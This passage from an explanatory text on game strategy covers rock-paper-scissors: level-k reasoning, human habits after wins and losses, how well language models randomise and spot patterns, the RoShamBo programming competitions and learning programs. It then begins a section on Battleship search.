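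The other evidence for a rock opening is weak. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, write that people favour rock on the first move, and cite two laboratory studies. One of these, *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors* (Dyson, Wilbiks and colleagues, 2016), reports that players chose rock 35.66 percent of the time, but that is an average over 300 rounds and tells us little about openings. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* reports that even over whole matches the preference for rock is slight, and that some studies do not find it.

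### Level-k reasoning

Suppose that people do favour rock as an opening. A player who knows this will open with paper, and a player who expects that will open with scissors. Economists call this level-k reasoning, where *k* is the number of steps the player thinks ahead. A level-0 player ignores the opponent and either chooses at random or picks a favourite. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player chooses the best response to level 1, and so on:

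| Level | Expects the opponent to throw | Throws |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | – | rock |
| **1** | rock | paper |
| **2** | paper | scissors |
| **3** | scissors | rock |

After three steps the reasoning returns to rock, and a level-4 player would throw paper again. Thinking further ahead does not always help: a level-2 player beats a level-1 player but loses to a level-0 player, because scissors loses to rock. To win, a player has to be one step ahead of the opponent, or one step plus a multiple of three.

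The auction houses Christie's and Sotheby's once played a round for the right to sell a Cézanne painting worth $12 million. Batzilis and colleagues recount that Christie's consulted an employee's eleven-year-old twin daughters, who recommended scissors because "Everybody expects you to choose 'rock'", which is level-2 reasoning. Sotheby's, which said it had no particular strategy, threw paper and lost. One round cannot show whether the twins' reasoning was right, since scissors would have won a third of the time against a random throw.

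A profitable opening stops being profitable if enough people learn about it. Given how often Roshambull players open with each throw, paper is the best opening. If 2 percent of the players switched to opening with paper every time, scissors would become slightly better than paper. If more players then opened with scissors, rock would become more attractive.

### Using an opponent's record

An opponent's record can be much more useful than the population's habits. Before each match, Roshambull showed each player a "scouting sheet" that gave the opponent's percentages of rock, paper and scissors on first throws and on all throws, and listed every throw from the opponent's last five matches. It did not show players their own record. Batzilis and colleagues prove that the sheet does not change the equilibrium, so an equilibrium player would ignore it.

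Many players used their opponent's record of opening throws. They opened with paper in 27 percent of matches when the opponent had opened with rock less than 25 percent of the time, and in 47 percent when the opponent had opened with rock more than 42 percent of the time. Among players with at least 100 matches, 47 percent showed a statistically significant reaction to the opponent's record.

Players reacted more strongly to longer records, which is sensible because a lopsided record of ten matches may be luck. The researchers calculated how much a player would gain on average from the best response to the opponent's recorded frequencies. When this apparent gain rose by one standard deviation, less experienced players became 14 percentage points more likely to choose that response if the opponent had played at least 47 matches, but only 1.6 points more likely if the opponent had played fewer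 than 14.

But they did not always choose the best response. Many players seemed to look for the throw that would beat the opponent's most common opening, without considering how often that throw would lose. Against Roshambull players as a whole, this method leads to scissors, which gains less than a third as much as paper.

The study also estimated how often players used each level of reasoning. At level 1, a player responds to the opponent's record, and at level 2, a player anticipates the opponent's response to the player's own record and responds to that. On average, experienced players used level 0 for 74 percent of their opening throws, level 1 for 18.5 percent and level 2 for 7.7 percent. Most players mixed levels 0 and 1. These estimates assume that players use only the three levels, so any other way of using the record would probably count as level 0.

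When records are on display, the levels of reasoning repeat every six steps instead of every three. A player's throw depends on the opponent's record at levels 1, 3 and 5, and on the player's own record at levels 2, 4 and 6. Level 7 is the first to give the same throw as level 1 for every pair of records.

Batzilis and colleagues compared how much players actually gained with how much they could have gained:

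| | Wins | Losses | Gain per 100 throws |
|---|---|---|---|
| **players with at least 100 matches** | 34.66% | 33.17% | 1.5 |
| **always level 1** | 35.09% | 32.61% | 2.5 |
| **always level 2** | 42.68% | 27.74% | 14.9 |
| **best response to predicted throws** | 41.66% | 27.37% | 14.3 |

For the last row, the researchers used half the data to estimate how players react to a record. They used that estimate to predict the throws in the other half, then calculated the best response to each prediction. These responses would have gained almost ten times as much as experienced players did.

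Responding to the opponent's record therefore helped only a little, but it made players easy to predict. If opponents respond to a record 14 percent of the time and otherwise choose uniformly at random, a level-2 player wins those 14 percent of the throws and breaks even on the rest, gaining 14 points per 100 throws. Few players used level 2, probably because they would have had to remember their own records. The calculation assumes that nobody adapts. If level-2 play had become common, players could have profited from level 3.

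### Habits after wins, ties and losses

Later in a match, players can also react to the previous round. *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, by Zhijian Wang, Bin Xu and Hai-Jun Zhou, reports an experiment with 360 students at Zhejiang University. The students played 300 rounds in groups of six, and a computer chose new pairs within each group every round. A loss scored 0 points, a tie 1, and a win between 1.1 and 100, depending on the group. Students earned money according to their scores.

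The researchers left out one group whose members rarely changed their throws. The other 354 students threw rock 36 percent of the time, paper 33 percent and scissors 32 percent, on average. These frequencies are close to equilibrium, but the groups tended to drift from slightly too much rock to slightly too much paper, then to scissors and back to rock. They completed a full cycle every 32 to 56 rounds on average, depending on the payoff for winning. Of the 59 groups, 48 moved in this direction overall. If everyone had chosen uniformly at random, neither direction would have been more common.

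The cycles came from how the students reacted to results. After a win, they were more likely to repeat the throw than to switch to either of the others. After a loss, in groups where a win paid at least 2 points, they most often switched to the throw their previous one would have beaten, such as from rock to scissors. A model using only these reactions predicted the speed of the cycles well. In the groups where a win paid 100 points, for example, it predicted 0.017 cycles per round, and the measured average was 0.018.

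*The Rock–Paper–Scissors Game* (2019), a review of this research, notes that cycles can appear even if players who switch are equally likely to pick either other throw, as long as players repeat a throw more often after some results than after others. For instance, when rock is common, players who throw paper win often. If winners tend to repeat their throws, paper becomes more common, and then scissors starts to win.

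Dyson and colleagues found similar habits in 31 students who each played 225 rounds against a computer. After a loss, the students were more likely to change their throw than to repeat it. After a tie, they tended to switch to the throw that would have beaten their last one, such as from rock to paper. They seemed to repeat their throws after a win, but this tendency was not statistically significant. The result of a round had a fairly large effect on the next choice (a partial eta squared of 0.18, or 18 percent of the variation left after setting other effects aside). The students threw rock 35.6 percent of the time, and the excess over one third could easily have been chance.

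All three habits amount to throwing whatever would have beaten the opponent's last throw. If Alice's rock loses to Bob's paper, she switches to scissors. If her rock ties with his rock, she switches to paper, and if her rock beats his scissors, she throws rock again. Dyson and colleagues point out one case of this, that students tended to throw rock after the computer had thrown scissors.

Bob can exploit the rule by throwing whatever his last throw beats. After throwing paper, he expects Alice to throw scissors, so he throws rock. Suppose she follows the rule 40 percent of the time and makes each of the other two throws 30 percent of the time. Bob then gains an average of 0.1 points per round, or 100 points in a thousand-round match, even if she throws rock, paper and scissors equally often overall.

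The students in Dyson's experiment lost nothing through their habits because the computer did not exploit them. It threw each shape exactly 25 times in every block of 75 rounds, in random order, so its throws were not quite independent. The researchers excluded two other students who had written down the results of each round.

It is unclear how common these habits are. Against opponents that could not be exploited, players in *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement* showed a small preference for rock but no general tendency to switch after a loss. *Behavioural and neural modulation of win-stay but not lose-shift strategies* (Forder and Dyson, 2016) varied how much wins and losses were worth, which made people more likely to repeat a winning throw but did not change how often they switched after losing. People also decided relatively quickly after a loss, which suggests that switching is more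 automatic and perhaps harder to control.

### Which patterns people can exploit

People notice some of their opponents' patterns. Brockbank and Vul, in *Adaptive Reasoning in Rock-Paper-Scissors*, had 58 fixed pairs of people play 300 rounds. If both players in a pair had chosen uniformly at random, the difference between their win counts would have had a standard deviation of about 14. The actual differences did not fit random play (χ² = 133.27 with 5 degrees of freedom), which suggests that many players were exploiting their opponents. *Recursive Adversarial Reasoning in the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game* also found that people exploited human opponents over 300 rounds while keeping regular habits of their own.

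Lopsided scores do not prove that the winner understood the loser's habits. If one player happens to favour paper and the other favours rock, the first will win more often without noticing the pattern. Experiments with computer opponents avoid this problem because the researchers know what the computer is doing.

Brockbank and Vul (2021), in *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*, had people play 300 rounds against one of eight programs, each designed to detect a different kind of pattern in the player's throws. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) explains that one program counted how often the player repeated the last throw, switched to the throw that beats it, or switched to the throw that loses to it. The program predicted that the player would do whichever of these had been most common so far, and played the throw that beats the predicted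 one.

Suppose a player has just thrown rock and has most often repeated their previous throw. The program predicts another rock and throws paper, so the player should throw scissors. Someone who kept the same three counts could predict almost every throw the program made and win nearly every round. Players in the 2021 study could sometimes exploit programs that looked for simple patterns like this, but not programs that looked for more complicated ones.

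People showed the same limits when the computer had habits of its own. In *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (2024), Brockbank and Vul added opponents that followed a fixed rule 90 percent of the time. According to the summary in *Understanding human limits in pattern recognition*, people easily exploited an opponent that usually threw rock after paper, for example. Against the three most complicated fixed rules, they won hardly more often than by chance. The experiments with both kinds of opponent involved a total of 411 people and 15 programs.

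Complicated patterns are harder to find partly because each situation comes up less often. If an opponent's next throw depends only on their own last throw, there are three situations, and the player sees about 100 examples of each in a 300-round match. If it depends on both players' last throws, there are nine situations and about 33 examples of each. If it depends on both players' last two throws, there are 81 situations and fewer than four examples of each.

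### Language models

Some language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, find these patterns better than people do. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues tested four models against the same 15 programs, with 20 matches of 300 rounds against each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 beat the programs with fixed rules more often than people did, largely because they found the patterns sooner. GPT OSS 120B did worse as its matches went on. None of the models could exploit the most complicated fixed rule.

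The researchers also searched for short computer programs that predicted each player's choices. The best simple program for people tracked only how often the opponent made each throw. The programs for the two Gemini models also tracked which throw the opponent tended to make after each one, and the program for GPT 5.1 tracked even more detail. These programs fit the choices well, but people and models may decide in some other way.

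In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 and a DeepSeek model against opponents that reasoned at levels 0, 1 and 2, with 40 rounds against each. GPT-5 adjusted its own level to the opponent's and did better than the 184 people who played the same game. For the models, the researchers replaced rock, paper and scissors with the letters J, Q and Z, because earlier work had found that language models are biased when they play with the usual names.

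Language models are much worse at choosing randomly. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six models in November 2026 on matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose one of two options. One player does better if the choices match, and the other does better if they differ. The models made each choice in a new conversation, so it resembled an opening throw.

In the version where each option should have a probability of one half, Gemma 4 chose the first option on the list in all 1,440 of its replies as the player who wanted to match. The other five models did so at least 96 percent of the time. An opponent who knew the order of the list could have won almost every round. The models had time to reason, and several worked out the correct probabilities but then settled on one option, with Gemma 4 writing in one reply, "But since I have to pick one." *Failure to Mix* (2025)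 had found the same problem in earlier models.

Foster also told the models which probabilities to use, from 1 to 99 percent, and measured how far their choices were from these targets. A tool that supplied random numbers nearly eliminated the errors, which the table gives in percentage points. In matching pennies, however, the models did not always use the tool when the payoffs were unequal:

| | Error without tool | Error with tool | Used tool in unequal games | Opponent's possible gain |
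|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 5.5** | 16.8 | 2.1 | nearly always | not clearly above 0 |
| **GPT-6 Luna** | 18.7 | 2.7 | 85% | not clearly above 0 |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | 15.5 | 3.0 | 38% (most unequal game) | 4–14% |
| **Nemotron 3.5 Lightning** | 18.7 | 1.0 | 94% | 4–14% |
| **Qwen3.8 27B** | 18.4 | 1.4 | 62% | 4–14% |
| **Gemma 4 31B** | 17.6 | 0.9 | 7% | 4–14% |

The last column shows how much more than the equilibrium payoff an opponent could earn against a model with access to the tool, averaged over all versions of the game. For the last four models, Foster reports only the range. The opponent would not need to have played the same copy of a model before, since different copies may share habits. These results may not hold for other models, or for these models with different instructions.

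The models also failed to choose randomly when Foster asked for equal probabilities and showed them their earlier choices. Five of the six switched options in 80 to 99 percent of consecutive decisions, whereas independent choices would switch half the time. People also switch too often, but by much less.

In rock-paper-scissors, *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 in 50-round matches. A program that looked for longer patterns in the model's throws gained 0.215 points per round, while a simpler one lost 0.118. Testing against only the simpler program would not have revealed the weakness. GPT-4.1 also favoured rock. When the researchers replaced the names of the throws with neutral symbols and varied their order, the model still preferred the symbol that stood for rock over the one listed first.

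The training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant may be part of the cause. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) compared models before and after such training in 500 ten-round matches against a program that had access to the probability the model gave each throw. The models did worse after the training, apparently because they put more probability on a single throw.

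*String Seed of Thought* (2025) proposes a remedy that needs no outside tool. The model writes a random string of characters and then works out its choice from the string. This made models harder to exploit in 100-round matches against a strong opponent. A die or a random number generator is still a safer source of throws, because the model has to produce the string itself.

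## Rock-paper-scissors tournaments between programs

A computer program can easily play uniformly at random by taking each throw from a random number generator. To win a tournament, it has to predict its opponents' throws without making its own easy to predict. In 1999 and 2000, Darse Billings ran two competitions for rock-paper-scissors programs at the University of Alberta, the First and Second International RoShamBo Programming Competitions (RoShamBo is another name for the game).

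### The rules

Each entry was a function written in C. In every round, it received the full record of both players' throws in the match so far and returned rock, paper or scissors. A match lasted 1,000 rounds, and Lanctot and colleagues report a time limit of one second.

Jason Hutchens, a doctoral student who entered a program called MegaHAL, asked whether a program could identify its opponent and use what it had learned in an earlier match. Billings replied that opponents were anonymous and that programs should keep no memory of previous matches. A program therefore had to find and exploit an opponent's patterns within a single match of a thousand rounds.

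Entrants knew in advance that the field would include deliberately weak programs, which Billings calls "dummy bots" in an article on the first competition. One always threw rock, one rotated through the three throws, and one took its throws from the digits of pi. Another, freqbot2, threw whatever beat the opponent's most common throw so far, much like the counter in the four-program field described earlier.

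Nobody could enter the uniform player, which Billings called "Random (Optimal)". Billings said people should not want to, because it was "guaranteed to finish in the middle of the pack" and could not come first without exploiting weaker programs. However, the earlier field of eleven programs showed that an average score does not guarantee a middle rank.

One person could enter several programs if they were independent of each other. If one of that person's programs lost to another by a large margin, Billings might score their match as a tie. Without this rule, an entrant could have submitted a program that always played rock alongside a serious one and collected 1,000 points from the match between them.

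All programs took part in two divisions. In the round robin, the size of every win and loss counted, so Billings expected the program best at exploiting weak opponents to win. In the other, the organisers would repeatedly eliminate the lowest finishers until only the strongest programs remained. Billings expected the winner there to beat every remaining opponent, perhaps by a small margin. The poker competitions described earlier used a similar pair of rules.

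*Playing Iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors with an Evolutionary Algorithm*, by Bédard-Couture and Kharma, instead describes the second ranking as a count of matches won, with any result within 50 points of zero treated as a tie. Under that rule, a uniform player would tie about 95 percent of its matches. A program that gained 40 points per match on average would win only about a third of its matches, compared with 94 percent if every positive score counted as a win. The rule stops luck from deciding many matches, but it also gives little credit for small, reliable advantages.

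### The results

The International Computer Games Association, in ICGA's *Roshambo*, a reference page on the game, lists the leading programs and their authors:

| Place | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Iocaine Powder (Dan Egnor) | Greenberg (Andrzej Nagorko) |
| **2** | Phasenbot (Jakob Mandelson) | Meminator (Doug Meserve) |
| **3** | MegaHAL (Jason Hutchens) | Iocaine Powder (Dan Egnor) |
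| **4** | RussRocker4 (Russ Williams) | Membot (Doug Meserve) |
| **5** | Biopic (Jonathan Schaeffer) | General Predictor (Don Beal) |

Membot also won a side contest for "mini-bots" in 2000. Another program, only nine statements of C long, would have won if anyone had entered it.

Nobody could enter the uniform player, but it appears in the 1999 results. In June 2000, a reader of those results observed on Slashdot, a news site popular with programmers, that it almost never won or lost by more than 20 points. Luck alone would produce a larger margin in about four of every ten single matches, so the published margins were probably averages over several tournaments. Billings had considered running several to reduce the effect of luck.

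Iocaine Powder, by contrast, won several matches by 999 points. Egnor wrote in the same thread that many of the serious entries were quite predictable and that a random player would not have come close to winning. A program that always played rock came 39th of 42.

### How Iocaine Powder chooses a throw

Egnor named the program after a poison in *The Princess Bride*, a novel and film in which a Sicilian tries to work out which of two cups the hero has poisoned. The hero may have foreseen any argument for choosing one cup, which is then a reason to choose the other. Iocaine Powder faces the same problem when its opponent may be guessing what it will do. It considers several depths of guessing and keeps a record of which would have worked. In each round it goes through four steps:

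1. Several predictors each forecast the next throw. According to Lanctot and colleagues, they include a random guess, a frequency count and pattern matching with six different lengths of history. A pattern matcher finds an earlier point in the match where the latest throws also occurred, and forecasts whatever came next.
2. The program works out six responses for each predictor, which differ in how many steps ahead they assume the opponent is thinking.
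3. It calculates how well each response would have scored in the rounds so far.
4. It plays the response with the best record.

Three of the six responses start from a forecast of the opponent's throw. The other three start from a forecast of Iocaine Powder's own throw, in case the opponent is using a similar predictor against it. Suppose the forecast is rock in both cases:

| Forecast | What the opponent does | Opponent's throw | Response |
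|---|---|---|---|
| **opponent will throw rock** | follows the forecast | rock | paper |
| | expects paper and beats it | scissors | rock |
| | expects rock and beats it | paper | scissors |
| **Iocaine Powder will throw rock** | expects rock and beats it | paper | scissors |
| | expects scissors and beats it | rock | paper |
| | expects paper and beats it | scissors | rock |

Going further would only repeat these responses, just as the levels of reasoning in Roshambull repeat after six steps. Bédard-Couture and Kharma call this method "Sicilian reasoning".

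A match against freqbot2 shows why Iocaine Powder needs to forecast its own throws. Suppose it has thrown rock most often. The frequency count then forecasts another rock, and freqbot2 throws paper to beat it. The response in the fourth row, scissors, wins. After a few rounds this response has the best record, so Iocaine Powder keeps using it.

The anticipator in the field of four programs beat the counter with the same trick, but it had no other method. Iocaine Powder can beat constant rock by predicting the opponent's most common throw, and a rotation by matching patterns. It doesn't need a list of possible opponents, because the records of its responses show which one suits the current opponent.

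The random guess is a defence against opponents that predict Iocaine Powder well. Against such an opponent, the other responses build up losing records while a random throw still averages 0, so the random guess tends to have the best record. Iocaine Powder then plays more or less uniformly until another response does better, but the points it lost before the switch still count.

Which response has the best record also depends on how many past rounds the program counts, since a response that worked for 500 rounds may have failed in the last ten. Bédard-Couture and Kharma mention a "meta-meta-strategy", a further layer that selects the method for choosing a response.

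The entrants in the second competition could read Iocaine Powder's source code, and most of the new programs took ideas from it. Only two finished above it. The winner, Greenberg, kept the same basic design and added more predictors, with more advanced pattern matching. Nagorko published Greenberg's code without documentation, so it is hard to tell which additions mattered most.

### Bait and switch

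Lee Daniel Crocker entered a program designed to exploit predictors like these with a strategy he called "bait and switch". It played predictably for several rounds so that the opponent would learn its pattern, then switched to moves that would beat an opponent exploiting that pattern.

Hutchens thought baiting and then switching could not work against a good opponent. In the thread started by Billings, he proposed "some sort of entropic law", by which the points sacrificed during the bait would always exceed the points gained after the switch. David desJardins, another contributor, called this "obviously wrong". He argued that baiting loses nothing on average if the opponent plays randomly, and that if the opponent does not, some strategy must win more points against it than it loses. Hutchens answered that a good predictor would quickly exploit the bait and quickly defend itself after the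 switch.

In theory, desJardins was right. Any program that departs from uniform play after some sequence of throws has a weakness, and an opponent may be able to reach it through a sacrifice, as when Bob gave up the opening round to Alice in an earlier example. Whether a particular bait works depends on how quickly the other program learns and forgets the pattern.

Suppose a player baits freqbot2 with 50 rounds of rock. Freqbot2 opens with rock, which ties, and then throws paper, so the player loses 49 points. The player then switches to scissors. Freqbot2 continues to throw paper until scissors has become as common as rock, which takes another 50 rounds, and the player wins all of them. After 100 rounds, the player is one point ahead. A player who predicted freqbot2's throws could have won all 100 rounds.

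If freqbot2 counted only the last ten throws, it would stop throwing paper after five rounds of scissors. The player would then gain only five points after losing 49. The player would do better with a five-round bait, losing four points and winning five.

Crocker's plan did badly in practice. A reader in the Slashdot thread noted that an entry called "Bait and Switch" had lost half its matches by 999 points. A program with that score has one tie and no wins, so either the entry failed to switch in those matches or its opponents predicted the switches too. A predictor can learn a fixed schedule of baiting and switching like any other pattern.

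### The scores of 43 programs

The 43 programs that Lanctot and colleagues tested came from Billings's competitions. They consist of 25 entries and 18 of the weak seeded programs. The table gives the results for some of them. The worst loss is a program's average loss per match to whichever of the others did best against it. The combined score is the average score minus this loss:

| | Average score | Worst loss | Combined score | Rank by average | Rank by combined score |
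|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Greenberg** | 288.15 | 3.6 | 284.5 | 1 | 1 |
| **Iocaine Powder** | 255.00 | 5.0 | 250.0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Phasenbot** | 232.2 | 111.7 | 120.5 | 3 | 7 |
| **Biopic** | 196.4 | 36.7 | 159.7 | 6 | 3 |
| **RussRocker4** | 172.3 | 529.8 | −357.4 | 8 | 29 |
| **uniform** | 0.2 | 1.2 | −1.0 | 27 | 17 |
| **freqbot2** | −341.7 | 999.0 | −1,340.7 | 39 | 39 |
| **constant rock** | −610.1 | 1,000.0 | −1,610.1 | 42 | 42 |

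Greenberg and Iocaine Powder won heavily and were hard to exploit. RussRocker4 did well against most of the field but lost an average of 530 points per match to one opponent. The uniform player rose ten places under the combined score because many programs that won more points on average also lost badly to at least one opponent.

Lanctot and colleagues weight the two parts of the combined score equally because both use the same units, but they say that other weights may suit other purposes. If the worst loss counted for less than about a third as much as the average, RussRocker4 would rank above the uniform player. If it counted for less than about half as much, Phasenbot would be third instead of Biopic. Greenberg comes first under any weighting that rewards a high average, since only the uniform player has a smaller worst loss.

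For an entrant in a round robin against these programs, the average score is enough, because it already includes the match against the worst opponent. The combined score counts that match twice, which makes sense for someone who expects opponents to find the weakness and exploit it more often. But the worst loss is the less reliable part of the combined score, since a better exploiter might win by more.

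### Skill, luck and the choice of opponents

Before the first competition, contributors to the thread argued about whether it could measure skill. Billings distinguished "optimal" play, which follows the equilibrium strategy, from "maximal" play, which exploits opponents' weaknesses. A maximal program has to leave the equilibrium to do this, so it risks losing to an opponent that outwits it.

Randolph Jones called the contest a "crap-shoot". Any program that does not play randomly is predictable in theory, so a strategy that gains against some opponents must be vulnerable to others. Jones concluded that the winner would be whoever was lucky enough to choose a strategy that worked well against the other entries. With only three possible throws, a clever program would have little opportunity to show its skill. Jones expected a purely random program to tie for the championship.

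Billings agreed that every such program has a weakness, but said the best were "objectively stronger than the rest". He compared them to chess programs, where the strong beat the weak even though perfect play supposedly leads to a draw. A strong rock-paper-scissors program would likewise beat a large field of weaker ones, and the exact makeup of the field would hardly matter. desJardins did not believe this, and asked why, if it were true, Billings had added "stupid programs to pick on".

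Jones was wrong about the random program, which finished far behind the leaders. The winners were not just lucky. Iocaine Powder came first in 1999 and third a year later, against many rivals that had borrowed from it. In the 43-program collection, no program beat Greenberg or Iocaine Powder by more than about five points per match on average. Both programs would therefore at least come close to breaking even in any tournament between programs from that collection.

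Programs can be strong in this sense because their opponents resemble each other. Lanctot and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the throws of 30 programs from the collection, without including the programs' identities in its input. It predicted 69 percent of throws correctly in matches between those programs and 56 percent in matches between the 13 programs left out of its training, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. A predictor that works against some programs therefore has a good chance of working against others that people have written.

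MegaHAL's third-place finish in 1999 also suggests that skill at prediction is fairly general. Hutchens originally wrote its algorithm to compress data, which also depends on predicting what comes next.

But a program's ranking depends more on the other entrants than Billings allowed. Before the contest, Hutchens reported that MegaHAL scored 17.5 times as much as the next best program in a trial field, but two programs finished above it in the contest itself. Even Greenberg did better than only five of the other programs against every opponent. Each of the remaining 37 did at least as well as Greenberg against at least one opponent, so enough copies of the right opponent could put a different program first.

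The chess comparison is also misleading in one respect, because a perfect chess player would still beat weak opponents, whereas equilibrium play in rock-paper-scissors only breaks even against them on average. To beat them, a program has to predict their moves, and someone who knew exactly how it made its predictions could design an opponent to beat it. Jones's argument about weaknesses is therefore correct when all possible opponents are considered, but Billings's argument describes the programs people actually entered well.

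A small tournament run by Bédard-Couture and Kharma shows how both the choice of opponents and luck affect the results. They took the best programs of several types from the website RPSContest, added a uniform player and their own new program, GAiRPS, and had each pair play ten matches. The site's top-ranked program, Tweak the best, finished fourth of six. The program ranked second on the site, a relative of Iocaine Powder, came first, winning 74 percent of its matches.

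The uniform player won 38 percent of its matches and came fifth. It was probably unlucky, since it could expect to win 49 percent whatever its opponents played. GAiRPS came second with 60 percent, but it won only a third of its rounds and often played randomly when its predictions had been poor. Each program played 50 matches, so luck could also explain much of GAiRPS's second place.

### Programs that learn

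Lanctot and colleagues also tested whether learning methods could match the competition winners:

| | How it learned | Average score | Worst loss | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PopRL** | against the 43 programs and a copy of itself | 258.0 | 11.0 | 247.0 |
| **Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters** | from text | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
| **best regret minimiser** | during each match | 164.8 | 16.3 | 148.5 |
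| **IMPALA** | against a copy of itself | 16.4 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| **Q-learning, remembering 10 rounds** | against a copy of itself | −0.5 | 8.6 | −9.1 |
| **Q-learning, remembering 1 round** | against a copy of itself | −531.3 | 994.5 | −1,525.8 |

(Lanctot and colleagues print 8.10 as the combined score of the Q-learning program with the longer memory, but its average score minus its worst loss is −9.1.)

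Programs trained only against copies of themselves averaged 18 points at best. During training, such a program never faces an opponent that always plays rock or rotates through the moves, so training does little to teach it to exploit them. R-NaD, a method designed to approach equilibrium, also scored close to zero.

Q-learning keeps a table of how well each throw has done in each situation. With a memory of one round, there are nine situations, and the program became so predictable that one opponent won almost every round against it. With a memory of ten rounds, there are about 3.5 billion situations. Even a million training matches contain only a billion rounds, so most of the table must have stayed empty. The ten-round version scored close to uniform play, probably because it had learned very little.

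A regret minimiser learns during the match. Its regret is the score it would have earned by repeating the best single throw all match, minus its actual score. Against any sequence of throws, the totals for constant rock, constant paper and constant scissors add up to zero, so the best total is never negative. A program with low regret therefore cannot lose by much to any opponent, and it wins nearly every round against constant rock.

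This does not help against an opponent that rotates, because every constant throw averages 0 against a rotation. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave the program a separate learner for each of the nine possible results of the previous round. Depending on the learning rule, the average score rose from 48–67 points to 165–178. Using the previous two rounds required 81 learners, each with only about twelve rounds to learn from. This hardly changed the average score but greatly increased the worst losses.

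In the best version, a single learner instead chose among the three throws and six simple rules, such as throwing whatever beats the opponent's last throw. It played whichever option had been working, much as Iocaine Powder does with its responses.

Lanctot and colleagues tested Chinchilla, a language model with no special training in rock-paper-scissors. They gave it the list of previous throws, used it to predict the opponent's most likely next throw, and played the throw that beats the predicted one. A version with 400 million parameters averaged 110 points per match but lost 323 points per match to Iocaine Powder. The version with 70 billion parameters lost only 29 points per match to Iocaine Powder.

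About two thirds of the larger model's total came from six opponents, including constant rock, the rotation and freqbot2. It would have averaged about 79 points against the other 37, and it lost on average to 15 of the 43. Its method also involved no chance, so an opponent with a copy of the model could have calculated every throw in advance and won all 1,000 rounds. Its worst loss of 45.8 is therefore a poor measure of how exploitable it was.

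PopRL, short for population reinforcement learning, was the only learning program in the study that came close to the competition winners. In each training match it faced either one of the 43 programs, chosen at random, or a copy of itself that was learning at the same time. The matches against the copy were meant to keep it from becoming easy to exploit. It also had to identify its opponent during training, a task that had raised scores against unfamiliar programs by 11 to 16 points per match in a related experiment.

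PopRL averaged 258 points, slightly more than Iocaine Powder, although its combined score was slightly lower. But PopRL had trained for a long time on the same programs it was tested against, while Egnor had to write Iocaine Powder without knowing most of the other entries. In the study's earlier training experiment, scores fell sharply against programs left out of training, which suggests that PopRL would do less well against new opponents.

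### Programs written by a language model

In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro write rock-paper-scissors programs over 20 steps. At each step, they calculated an equilibrium mix of the programs written so far and asked Gemini to write a new program that would beat it. After the last step, they tested the equilibrium mix against the same 43 opponents.

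They compared several ways of writing each program. Gemini could write it in a single attempt, or revise it up to ten times if it was losing to the current mix. It could also work within AlphaEvolve, a system that generates many variations of a program and develops the most successful ones further. Gemini saw either its opponents' code or a summary of how they played:

| | Average score | Worst loss | Combined score |
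|---|---|---|---|
| **up to ten revisions, with opponents' code** | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
| **single attempt, with summaries** | 130.2 | 66.7 | 63.5 |
| **up to ten revisions, with summaries** | 99.3 | 31.6 | 67.7 |
| **AlphaEvolve** | 50.5 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| **neural networks instead of written programs** | −108.9 | 423.2 | −532.1 |
| **Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters** | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |

The Gemma 3 row gives the result of repeating the Chinchilla experiment, in which a language model simply predicts the next throw. Gemma 3 did nearly as well as Chinchilla with fewer than half as many parameters.

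AlphaEvolve searched most extensively for programs that would beat the current mix, but it had the lowest average score of the written programs. Hennes and colleagues explain that an equilibrium mix gives weak programs little weight, so a new program gains almost nothing by exploiting them. The 43 opponents include many weak programs, so AlphaEvolve missed many points by not exploiting them. It had the smallest worst loss, but that figure varied so much between the five runs that its advantage over the revised programs is uncertain.

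None of these methods came close to Greenberg's average of 288 points or Iocaine Powder's 255. Unlike PopRL, the written programs had not trained against the test opponents, so their scores are a fairer measure of how well they play against unfamiliar opponents. Gemini's training data may have included information about the old competitions, since Egnor published a full description of Iocaine Powder. Models newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro might well write stronger programs.

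## Battleship: placing ships, searching and opening shots

A rock-paper-scissors player who chooses each option with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent, but a Battleship player who fires at random squares loses almost every game to a competent opponent. Whether hiding ships uniformly at random is the best choice depends on the board and on what counts as winning.

### The rules and two uses of chance

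Versions of Battleship differ in their boards and fleets. In the version Robinson (2013) calls predominant, each player secretly places five ships on a 10-by-10 grid. The ships are straight lines of 5, 4, 3, 3 and 2 squares, usually called the carrier, battleship, cruiser, submarine and destroyer. They lie horizontally or vertically, may not overlap, and cover 17 of the 100 squares. The players then take turns naming a square on the other's grid. The opponent answers "hit" or "miss" and announces when a ship sinks, which happens once the other player has hit all its squares. The first player to sink the other's fleet wins.

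People who recommend playing Battleship at random may mean placing the ships randomly or firing randomly. Random placement is reasonable because a player has to choose a layout before learning anything about the opponent's shots, and one who always used the same layout would lose quickly to anyone who remembered it.

Firing at random wastes the information from a hit. If a shot hits a ship without sinking it, the rest of the ship must lie in the same row or column, including at least one neighbouring square, but a random shooter may next fire at the far side of the board.

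DataGenetics, a website that analyses board games, ran 100 million simulated games with each of several ways of firing, all against randomly placed fleets:

| | Median number of shots to sink the fleet |
|---|---|
| **random squares** | 97 |
| **random search on half the squares, then the neighbours of each hit** | 64 |
| **probability map** | 42 |

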